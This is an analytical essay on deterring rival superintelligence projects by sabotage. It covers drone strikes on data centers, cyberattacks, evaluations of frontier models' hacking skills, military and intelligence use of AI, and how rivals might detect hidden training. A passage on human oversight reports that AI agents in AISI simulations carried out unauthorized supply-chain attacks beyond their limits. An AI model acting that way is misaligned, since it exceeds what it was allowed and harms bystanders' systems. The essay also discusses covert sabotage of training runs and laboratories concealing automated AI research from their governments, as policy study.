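Laboratories that train AI models also use several sites, and the American ones have far more spare capacity than Yandex. That advantage could shrink as companies build larger campuses, where training is cheaper and simpler because the chips are close together. Vogt and Kollars describe planned American campuses of 7, 9 and 11 gigawatts, each several times larger than the first phase of Stargate UAE, and warn that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen such places. An attacker would then have fewer targets to hit.

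A strike on chips also does not destroy a finished model. The model is a set of files, called weights, which its owner can copy to other buildings or countries. Laboratories also regularly save copies of a training run in progress, so one that stores them elsewhere loses hours or days of work and can resume when it finds other chips. To stop a dangerous model by force, a rival would have to act before the laboratory finished it, which means knowing roughly when that will be.

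The record suggests that a successful attack on a single site would set a country back anywhere from six months to more than a year. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) estimates that rebuilding Yandex's sites will take up to six months if Ukraine does not strike them again, and most of the experts the Associated Press consulted expected months or even years. AWS's recovery has already taken more than six months.

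A country as a whole would recover faster than its worst-hit site. Suppose a country doubles its stock of AI chips every year, in line with the yearly doubling of investment in AI training that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and a rival destroys 90% of the stock in one night without touching the chip factories. Because the stock was due to double, the country adds as many chips over the following year as it had before the attack. With the surviving tenth, it ends the year with 110% of its old stock. It would otherwise have reached that level in less than two months, so it is about ten months behind. After a second year it is between four and five months behind, and the gap keeps shrinking.

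The calculation favors the defender by assuming that new buildings and power lines are finished on schedule and that investors keep paying for them. But it leaves out the government's power to give every surviving chip to one laboratory. If the leading laboratory used a tenth of the country's chips before the attack, it could have as many the day after, provided a tenth survived. A rival could lengthen the delay by striking repeatedly or by attacking the chip factories, which are few and hard to replace. Both would be much larger acts of war than a raid on a data center.

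Drones or missiles could probably delay an AI project but not prevent one. Delay may still be very valuable to the attacker. If, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, an intelligence recursion could make a lead of a few months permanent, a country six months behind would gain a lot from a strike that set its rival back ten months. But it would have to use those months to catch up or negotiate. The country it had bombed would have strong reason to race harder and would be unlikely to trust any offer of limits.

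Fear of attack may delay some projects more cheaply than an attack would. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the space at the Abu Dhabi campus, but it has not signed a lease more than a year after officials announced the campus, according to Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal. The war is a plausible cause, but the report does not establish this. Martin points to the rising cost of insuring property in the Gulf. If investors move the largest clusters out of the region, some will go to the American interior, where drones from Iran or China cannot reach them.

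### Should data centers stay vulnerable?

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their largest AI data centers open to attack. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each other to two small missile-defense sites, and later one. The reasoning was that a country able to stop incoming missiles might feel safe enough to strike first, so both sides were safer if both remained exposed. By the same reasoning, a state with a bombproof training cluster could run a superintelligence project without fearing sabotage. Even rumors of such a cluster could cause a panic, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings that nobody will build one.

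They also doubt that burying data centers would work. By their estimate, an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and costs several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a hard engineering problem, and enlarging it tenfold later would be close to impossible. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals would have several years to interfere with the construction.

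The Emirates are revising their plans for the Abu Dhabi data center project in response to the strikes of 2026, six people told Reuters. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites around the country. Three said the new design includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and one expected blast-resistant concrete. Officials are also considering building some of it underground. Two of the sources said the most sensitive data, including data the military uses, might be put inside mountains. The Emirati AI company G42, which leads the project, says work is going as planned.

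Russia's official recommendations go further. According to The Insider's Russian edition, its digital ministry sorted important data centers into three classes and recommended that new ones in the top class be built underground or in bunkers. It also recommended that existing sites put up anti-drone nets and make themselves harder to see from the air. Cybernews' *Russian data centers seek cover from Ukraine’s drones* reports that the measures could raise prices for customers by about 10%. That figure isn't comparable to the much larger American estimate, because it covers nets and jamming at fairly small sites as well as bunkers, while Hendrycks and colleagues are estimating the cost of burying the largest cluster on Earth.

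Defending data centers can also give the state more control over them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* that a decree Vladimir Putin signed in August lets the Russian government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, and that the rules are affecting data centers. A rival worried about state-run AI projects would have reason to watch how a government uses such powers.

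American analysts have mostly argued for defense. Vogt and Kollars want military planners to treat data centers as key terrain. Harding points out that technology companies have no armies or air defenses. She wants the US government to declare that it will regard an attack on a critical American company as an attack on the United States, and to respond to the first such attack with "decisive force". She also wants the government to share more intelligence with the companies and perhaps to act as their backup insurer in wartime.

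These analysts are thinking of Iran, Russia and terrorists, but a declaration like Harding's would also cover a Chinese strike on a runaway superintelligence project. MAIM depends on the victim accepting such a strike as a limited act, and under Harding's policy the United States would have promised in advance not to accept it as one.

The comparison with the 1972 treaty is weakest here. Washington and Moscow could accept being vulnerable to each other's missiles because almost no other country had any. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not bind Iran, and many governments and some armed groups can get cheap drones. Banks, hospitals and phone networks also depend on these data centers, so a government that left them undefended to reassure China would also expose its citizens to attacks by others.

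Critics can add that leaving data centers exposed would achieve little. If the United States and China cannot reliably deny each other advanced AI, because each has many sites, copies of its models, and factories or suppliers that keep providing new chips, then vulnerable data centers are a poor guarantee that neither will develop it. They might even tempt a frightened government into a strike that gains it less than a year. Frelinger and Mueller's proposal at RAND to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt fits this view. The claim looks right about a single wave of strikes, but it is less certain about a long campaign that included chip factories, or a strike timed for the months when a recursion was starting. Anyone who accepts the claim has given up the physical attacks on the MAIM escalation ladder and is relying on cyberattacks.

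The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the defenses now on sale would not stop a great power. Nets, jammers and cheap interceptors work against the kinds of drones Iran and Ukraine use, but not against hypersonic missiles. The 1972 treaty similarly restricted defenses against ballistic missiles but left both countries free to defend themselves against bombers, which the Soviet Union did on an enormous scale. An agreement about data centers could allow drone defenses everywhere and forbid deep burial of the largest training clusters. Burying one would take years of digging that satellites could see, so cheating would be hard to hide.

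Such a bargain would weaken deterrence. If drones cannot reach a cluster, a state that has run out of cyberattacks has to choose between missiles and doing nothing, and using missiles would be a large escalation. Building data centers in remote places would make a missile strike a little less terrible, because fewer people live nearby. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reported that drones that attacked Balakovo on the night of the Sberbank strike also damaged several apartment buildings and killed one person. Two-thirds of planned data centers in the United States are already set for rural areas, because energy is cheaper there.

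Dispersal would be the hardest thing for a treaty to handle. Spreading chips over many ordinary sites protects them from drones and missiles, and it looks the same whether a government is protecting its banks or hiding a training run. Training one model across distant sites is slower and needs very fast links between them, but it is possible. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 in several data centers. Inspectors can count bunkers, but to tell whether forty modest data centers are jointly training one model, they would need access to data on what the chips are doing.

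## Do military cyber and intelligence AI make the threat of sabotage believable?

Drones and missiles could set a rival's AI program back by months, but at the risk of a war. MAIM therefore relies mostly on hackers and spies, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended. Since their paper appeared, frontier models have become much better at breaking into computers, and American military and intelligence agencies have begun to use these models. This makes some threats of sabotage more believable, mainly the milder ones that the United States could make.

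### What a saboteur has to do

A state that wants to stop a superintelligence project has to find it, get access to it, and delay it long enough to matter, ideally without killing anyone. A missile can do the damage but doesn't help find the target. A spy who can read a laboratory's internal messages might learn things satellites can't show, for instance that the laboratory is about to hand its research over to AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in a phone or an office chat program would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

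Cyber sabotage can also go undetected. The results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a developer whose new model turns out badly may never suspect an attack. Cyber sabotage is also less risky for the attacker than a missile strike. Delaney points out that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while bombing a rival's civilian AI project would be far outside accepted behavior.

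MIRI doubts that quiet sabotage would achieve much. Developers measure a model closely as it trains, so they would probably notice the interference long before training ended and go back to an earlier copy. An attack on the hardware would have to spread across many machines of different makes, run by different companies, and someone could cut the power before it reached most of them.

Delaney describes a kind of sabotage that need not slow training. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might hesitate to trust the model with military work. Proving that a model contains no such code is very hard. The claim would hurt a government more if its military already relied on the model.

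Espionage could also make sabotage unnecessary. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal a frontier model if it wanted to. A reply defending MAIM, posted beneath their essay, counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between China and the United States. China would still have fewer chips to run the model on.

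### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. The attack killed nobody and did not start a war, even though it hit Iran's most sensitive program.

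The physical damage is fairly well established. United Nations inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz, and their records suggest that Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 around the end of 2009, which matches MIRI's figure of 11%.

How much time Iran lost is much less certain, because no one can observe what it would have produced without the attack. In 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. That estimate came from one of the governments thought to have run the operation. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2013, found the evidence of damage inconclusive and argued that the attack may even have benefited Iran. Its enrichment capacity kept growing, and it learned where its defenses were weak.

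The higher estimate would be a long delay in an AI race, but Stuxnet had an easier target in one respect. Natanz had thousands of nearly identical centrifuges in one place, and Iran could not simply buy more from a supplier or rent some elsewhere, as an American laboratory can with chips.

Stuxnet also deterred nobody while it was secret. Iran's engineers at first blamed faulty equipment, and a government that believes its equipment is merely faulty has no reason to change its policy. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who is responsible, but it must at least suspect sabotage.

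### How good frontier models are at hacking

The most informative public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

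AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. The newer Mythos also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs pumps and turbines, so it is the test most similar to the Stuxnet attack. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

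Both simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones. The model started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Even a laboratory with lax security has staff who would respond to an alarm.

It is clearer how fast AI models' cyber skills are improving than how good they are now. AISI estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours, so these tests can no longer measure the best models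 well.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its new general model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale (*Path to Astra*, 2026). No earlier OpenAI model had reached it. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

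Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In sessions led by human experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

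Outside evidence supports the improvement, though the rating is OpenAI's judgment. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, against 34 for Sol. That is a large gain, but 62% of the challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI's published results cover only a browser and an operating system, so readers have to trust the company that "many" critical systems are similarly vulnerable. None of the tests involved damaging a training run without anyone noticing.

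### Who is using these models to attack

The strongest claim about intelligence use is that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. The Financial Times reported this in June 2026, citing people familiar with the arrangement, who said about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) adds that these sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only adapting the model and teaching people to use it. The sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China and Iran. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic had confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using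 Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

The NSA seems to have started with defense. It was reportedly among the first 40 or so organizations with access to Mythos, and it tried the model on its own systems before looking for flaws in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Later in June, DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5, a successor model, because of the new limits. An adversary weighing an American threat to hack its laboratories might reasonably discount a tool that the White House can withdraw from the NSA.

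The Army is more open about its plans. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that the command was building a "workforce" of AI agents to run, defend and attack networks, and that for now a human checked all their work. In July, a program tied to the command had asked companies to propose an agent, mainly for offensive missions, that "must operate with minimal human oversight". Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) says it is not known whether the program has produced a working tool. Eubank's statement and the July request can both be accurate, because he was describing current practice and the request is for a future product.

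Human oversight matters here because MAIM depends on limited acts, and current agents do not reliably stay within limits. Experts warned that the Army's agents might pass through the networks of a water utility or a small business on the way to a target. OpenAI found that Astra respected explicit restrictions far better than Sol. But AISI reported later in September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (which reach a victim through software it gets from someone else) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mythos 5 attempted one during AISI's own testing. A government that sent such an agent to degrade one training run could not promise that the agent would leave everything else alone.

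Much less is publicly known about China's use of AI for hacking, and the best-documented case again involves an American model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a few cases.

### Training frontier models to stop frontier models

The best tools for policing a rival's frontier AI are frontier models. Astra and Mythos are both general models, so a state that builds the best AI hacker also moves closer to a recursion. The need for a believable threat of sabotage gives it a reason to keep going. Its rival, which can see the training but not the motive, has the same reason to continue.

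The advantage also fades fast. In July AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made, so the gap could widen again. But if the trend of early 2026 continued, a state that stopped training for a year would end it with tools that could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as its rival's could. (Doubling every 4.7 months gives a factor of nearly six over twelve months.)

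In August a senior US official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), and the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new ones. Tom's Hardware describes an executive order that asks companies to give the government their leading models 30 days before anyone else gets them. Testing before release is a sensible safety measure, but it also gives an agency that attacks foreign networks early access to each new model, which makes that agency a poor advocate for training fewer of them.

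States can weaken this circle in several ways. A state can get more out of a model it already has by using more computing power for each attack. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (word fragments), and Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit. If the red line is a recursion, ordinary training of a better hacking model does not cross it. And if both countries stopped training together, neither would need new tools to get past defenses built by the other's new models. But none of this helps a state that expects its rival to cheat, because it would have agreed not to build the tools it needs to punish cheating.

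Another problem is that MAIM relies on the state that is behind to sabotage the one that is ahead, and the leader will usually have the stronger model, including for defense. A laboratory can use its newest system to search its own networks for flaws months before a competitor has anything as good. In July AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, trailed the best closed American models on cyber tasks. If hacking depended only on model quality, China would find it hardest to sabotage an American project just when it most feared the American lead, and missiles would look more attractive. The problem is less severe because hacking also depends on patient human experts and insiders, and an attacker needs only one way in.

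### Tools that help defenders and wear out

Defenders are using the same models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Mythos so they can repair their own software, and WinBuzzer reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The American cyberdefense agency, CISA, got full access to Mythos Preview in June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real ones. Defenders are presumably repairing some flaws that an intelligence agency had planned to exploit.

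A cyberweapon may also work only once. When its victim discovers the attack, the software's makers fix the flaw for everyone, as Microsoft did with the Windows flaws that Stuxnet used. OpenAI is reporting to V8's maintainers the two previously unknown flaws that Astra used, and the attack will stop working once they are fixed. A state can parade a missile or test it over the ocean, but it cannot show a rival a particular way into a laboratory without losing it. Models that find new flaws quickly make lost ones easier to replace. They also mean a state must keep renewing its arsenal, which gives it more reason to train models.

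Weapons that may soon stop working can tempt their owners to strike early. Suppose Chinese hackers have a hidden way into an American laboratory and expect a software update to close it next month. They can use it now, against a project that may be harmless, or risk having no access when a project is dangerous. If a recursion would take only weeks, as some of MAIM's critics fear, the hackers would need access long before it began. Hendrycks and Khoja say a recursion would take months to years in most projections, which would leave time to find another way in.

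Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that states may be tempted to act before they lose the chance, and mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to worries about premature attacks by arguing that any race to superintelligence creates these worries, with or without MAIM. That is true of the fear of falling behind, but the pressure to use a tool before it stops working comes specifically from relying on cyberattacks.

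### Would a rival believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that the threatened state can deter sabotage too. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Even if Chinese leaders believed that American superintelligence might dominate them, they could prefer that risk to nuclear war. Sabotage might also fail, since data centers can be rebuilt and training can move elsewhere, and a state that doubts its attack would work will hesitate to threaten one. Washington could exploit these doubts by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its laboratories and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without clear red lines.

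MIRI adds that a government will tolerate considerable disruption if it expects superintelligence to bring permanent security, or expects to be subjugated if it comes second. In two tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and laboratories of a future AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, but both continued, though more slowly. MIRI's author had yet to see a game in which sabotage halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. He also allows that cautious leaders might give up a project with a high chance of failure even if the possible gain seemed to justify the risk.

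Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be willing to sabotage rival AI projects because their intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on foreign technology and prepare attacks on it. These agencies would need no new doctrine to target AI data centers. They add that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as a proportionate defense that other governments would come to accept.

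This argument is persuasive about preparation, and the American programs of 2026 support it, but it is less persuasive about carrying out an attack big enough to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American nuclear threat against cyberattacks as a vague red line that works, and the same red line would protect an American superintelligence project. China could probably steal files or spoil a training run without coming close to that line, but an attack that disabled a laboratory's data centers for a year, or the power plants that feed them, might well cross it. The attacks a rival can most believably threaten would therefore do the least to stop a project.

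Better hacking tools could narrow that gap if they let a state do lasting damage quietly, and so could weaker security at the target. Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to keep laboratories below the highest security standard, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing and have no need for missiles. The NSA is unlikely to accept weaker security for a model that its own hackers use against China.

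## Can a rival tell a military AI program from a bid for superintelligence?

Better hacking tools help MAIM only if a state knows which project to attack. It may have to identify the project from satellite images, public records, trade data and spies' reports, because inspections need the suspected country's consent. The same companies that hope to build superintelligence now supply armies, and armies have good reasons to hide what they do with AI.

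### Why some technologies are hard to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace many failures of arms control to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widely integrated, they see a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty, so governments refuse to let them in.

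Warships are easy to tell from civilian ships because their guns and armor are visible, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, and most countries have accepted such inspections. Anti-satellite weapons are hard to identify because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. The Soviet Union wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States refused. American officials also thought that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions would reveal too much.

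*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this work to the clusters that train frontier models. It places them between ballistic missiles in silos, which are large and stay in one place, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Outsiders can find a training cluster because it is a big industrial installation, but they can't easily tell whether it serves research, commercial products, intelligence analysis, military programs or several of these at once.

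Under MAIM, a rival also has to tell a bid for superintelligence from everything else, which is a different distinction from the one Vaynman and Volpe studied. The bid might come from a company with no military customers. The same technology can be easy to distinguish in one of these ways and hard in the other, so the table, which is this reference's own assessment, treats them separately.

| Technology | Can an outsider tell military from civilian use? | Can an outsider tell it from a bid for superintelligence? | Integration |
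|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Often not, especially for small drones and their factories | Yes | High |
| Decision-support systems | Rarely, because they run on ordinary servers | Only if the outsider knows that the servers run finished models | High |
| Frontier training | Rarely, because one training run can produce a model for every kind of customer | Not reliably, because any frontier run could be a step toward superintelligence | High |
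| Automated AI research | Hardly at all | It may be the bid itself, but it resembles ordinary use of AI agents | Rising quickly inside laboratories |

Drones pose little difficulty for MAIM because they need so little computing that a rival would not mistake a drone factory for a superintelligence project. They would be much harder to handle under a treaty that banned military models and allowed civilian ones.

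Automated AI research is the hardest case and the activity that MAIM's proponents most want to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a recursion, in which AI improves AI, with 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. The copies would mostly run inference, as a data center does when it answers customers' questions or helps an army plan. They would also run training experiments, as every AI laboratory does. According to MIRI, the step from acceptable uses, such as AI agents that write software by themselves, to a decisive advantage is extremely short.

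### What counts as acceptable use

Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to spare acceptable uses of AI, but their only example is consumer services, and they do not say whether military AI counts. They presumably consider much of it acceptable, since they recommend it two chapters later, but a rival government need not draw that inference.

A single data center could host a public chatbot, an air force system that ranks targets, and a laboratory that uses AI agents to design its next model. Under the paper's terms, the chatbot is acceptable and the laboratory might be starting a recursion, but the air force system fits no category. A cautious Chinese planner could group it with the chatbot, since both run finished models, or with the laboratory's research, as another sign that Washington is using AI to get ahead.

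The paper could fix part of this by stating that running finished models for an army is acceptable. The planner would then need to know that the air force was only running finished models, which is hard to see from outside.

### What the buildings show

Large data centers are fairly easy to find. According to the *Methodology* that the research institute Epoch AI uses to track AI data centers, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images. Researchers can estimate how much power the computers use by counting the fans on the cooling units, and the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Building permits and company statements add detail, at least in the United States, where local governments often publish permits.

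Even so, Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency could do better because it has its own satellites and can intercept communications, but some gaps would remain. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which gave an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

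Satellites can easily detect large undeclared data centers, though Hendrycks and colleagues make the claim without limiting it to large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A 100,000-chip cluster would use about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so satellites should detect it unless its owner went to great trouble to hide it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide a cluster of that size under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Rivals would have their best chance of catching it during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.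 Data centers in mines or excavated caverns would be easier to maintain than underwater ones, and a government could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

The bigger difficulty is telling what a visible building is for. Epoch AI says laboratories' deals to rent space from cloud companies are often secret, so it sometimes cannot tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. Size can still help rule out sites. A 5-megawatt building at a military base is very unlikely to be a bid for superintelligence by itself, and a rival can ignore most of an army's AI based on size alone.

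### Power, chips and people

Power use over time is more informative than total power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), an engineering review, finds that training and inference need comparable amounts of power. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, with sudden drops that last seconds, while power use for inference rises and falls irregularly with demand.

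Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this difference to detect training runs. During training, all the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, which produces a regular pulse in the site's power use. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators were not trying to hide them, with a 1% false alarm rate. They have not yet tried it on a real data center. It also requires at least two readings a second from a meter on the site's own power supply, and a foreign government could get those only by agreement or through a spy.

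Even a perfect detector of this kind could not distinguish a military program from a bid for superintelligence. It finds a regular pulse, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other workloads with a similar cycle would also set it off. An army that adapts a model to its own intelligence reports is training, while a laboratory using 10,000 AIs as researchers to write code is mostly doing inference. A rival that treated training as the danger sign could attack the army's project and overlook the laboratory's use of AI to improve AI.

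Chip purchases have the same weakness as buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and nearly 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner, which is easily enough for a large hidden cluster. Even a rival that knew who bought every chip would not know what the chips were being used for.

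Staffing and publications can be better evidence, because a change in what scientists do may show what a project is for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, which they were. The missing papers were evidence because physicists normally published their results. Today frontier AI laboratories keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so it is not unusual for one to stop publishing.

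A sudden move of top researchers to one guarded site would be stronger evidence of a bid for superintelligence, but military work can require that too. Hiring might even fall if AI systems took over all the research on building better AI.

A laboratory might hide its progress for several reasons. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, suggests that a company might conceal automated research because it feared its own government would nationalize it. This is a problem for MAIM because a foreign power would be threatening a government that did not know the project existed.

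The post also raises an objection to such secrecy, which is that training powerful models may require interaction with customers. If so, a laboratory that started a recursion would still have paying users, but it would have a strong reason to move chips from them to its own research. Any subscriber, including a foreign intelligence officer, could then notice slower service or higher prices. A laboratory that kept buying chips while it released nothing new would look suspicious for the same reason. I think this is the most useful sign a state can follow openly. It is not conclusive, because a laboratory that set aside chips for an army would also have fewer for the public.

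### What a military contract is worth as evidence

Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a new American cluster is part of a bid for superintelligence. She then learns that its owner has a military contract, which she believes is three times as likely if the cluster is part of a bid as if it is not.

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The evidence is three times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies the odds by three and gets 3 to 9, or 25%.

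The same result is easier to see with a hundred clusters, ten of which are bids. If 60% of the bids and 20% of the others have military contracts, then six bids and 18 other clusters have them, so a cluster with a contract has a 25% chance of being a bid. Only four of the 76 clusters without a contract are bids, so the analyst's suspicion of those falls from 10% to about 5%.

Now suppose nearly every laboratory signs a military contract, so that all ten bids and all 90 ordinary clusters have one. The chance that a cluster with a contract is a bid is then 10 out of 100, or 10%, the same as her starting estimate. She also no longer has a group of clusters without contracts that she could worry less about.

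The United States is close to this position. Eight companies have agreements covering the Pentagon's classified networks, and even Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded from its contracts, has reportedly supplied Mythos to the NSA. American analysts have reason to assume that any leading Chinese laboratory could be helping the army, because of China's policy of military-civil fusion.

An ordinary military AI contract no longer gives a rival much reason to suspect a bid for superintelligence, so signing one more should not bring sabotage closer. The type of contract could still matter a great deal. Most armies will buy finished models, but an army that decides what the next general model learns is much closer to running a superintelligence project. Governments rarely publish the terms that would show which kind of contract they have signed, so a rival usually learns only that a contract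 exists.

Analysts can also go wrong by counting one fact several times. Suppose the analyst notices a military contract, new guards around the site, and a halt in publications, and judges each to be three times as likely in a bid for superintelligence as in an ordinary military program. If the signs were independent, she could triple the odds for each one, raising them from 1 to 9 (10%) to 27 to 9 (75%). But a classified contract may itself require the guards and the silence. If it always does, they add no evidence beyond the contract, so she should triple the odds only once, to 3 to 9 (25%). An agency that overlooked this would treat a routine defense program as a probable bid for superintelligence.

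### Can states see progress in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that such uncertainty undermines MAIM as a whole. States mostly watch computing power, chips and data centers, but progress can also come from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellite images can't show. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which cost considerably less and needed less infrastructure than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

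Arnold also argues that a breakthrough could come too fast for a rival to confirm it and act, and that a rival would have a great deal to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, many of them at several sites. Arnold adds that the spying MAIM needs looks much like theft. A rival that copies a laboratory's plans to gauge its progress could also use them to catch up, and the laboratory's government has no way to know which the rival intends.

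He thinks China has the easier task for now, because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese companies often release their models for anyone to download, which shows outsiders what those models can do, but only after the companies have finished them. The releases do not reveal what the companies have kept back.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do to worries about premature attacks, that any race to superintelligence has this problem. MAIM at least offers ways to reduce it, such as talks about red lines and, later, mutual transparency. They also rely on frontier data centers being large and hot, and on a recursion lasting months or years. Hendrycks has separately written that a recursion would be "discernible".

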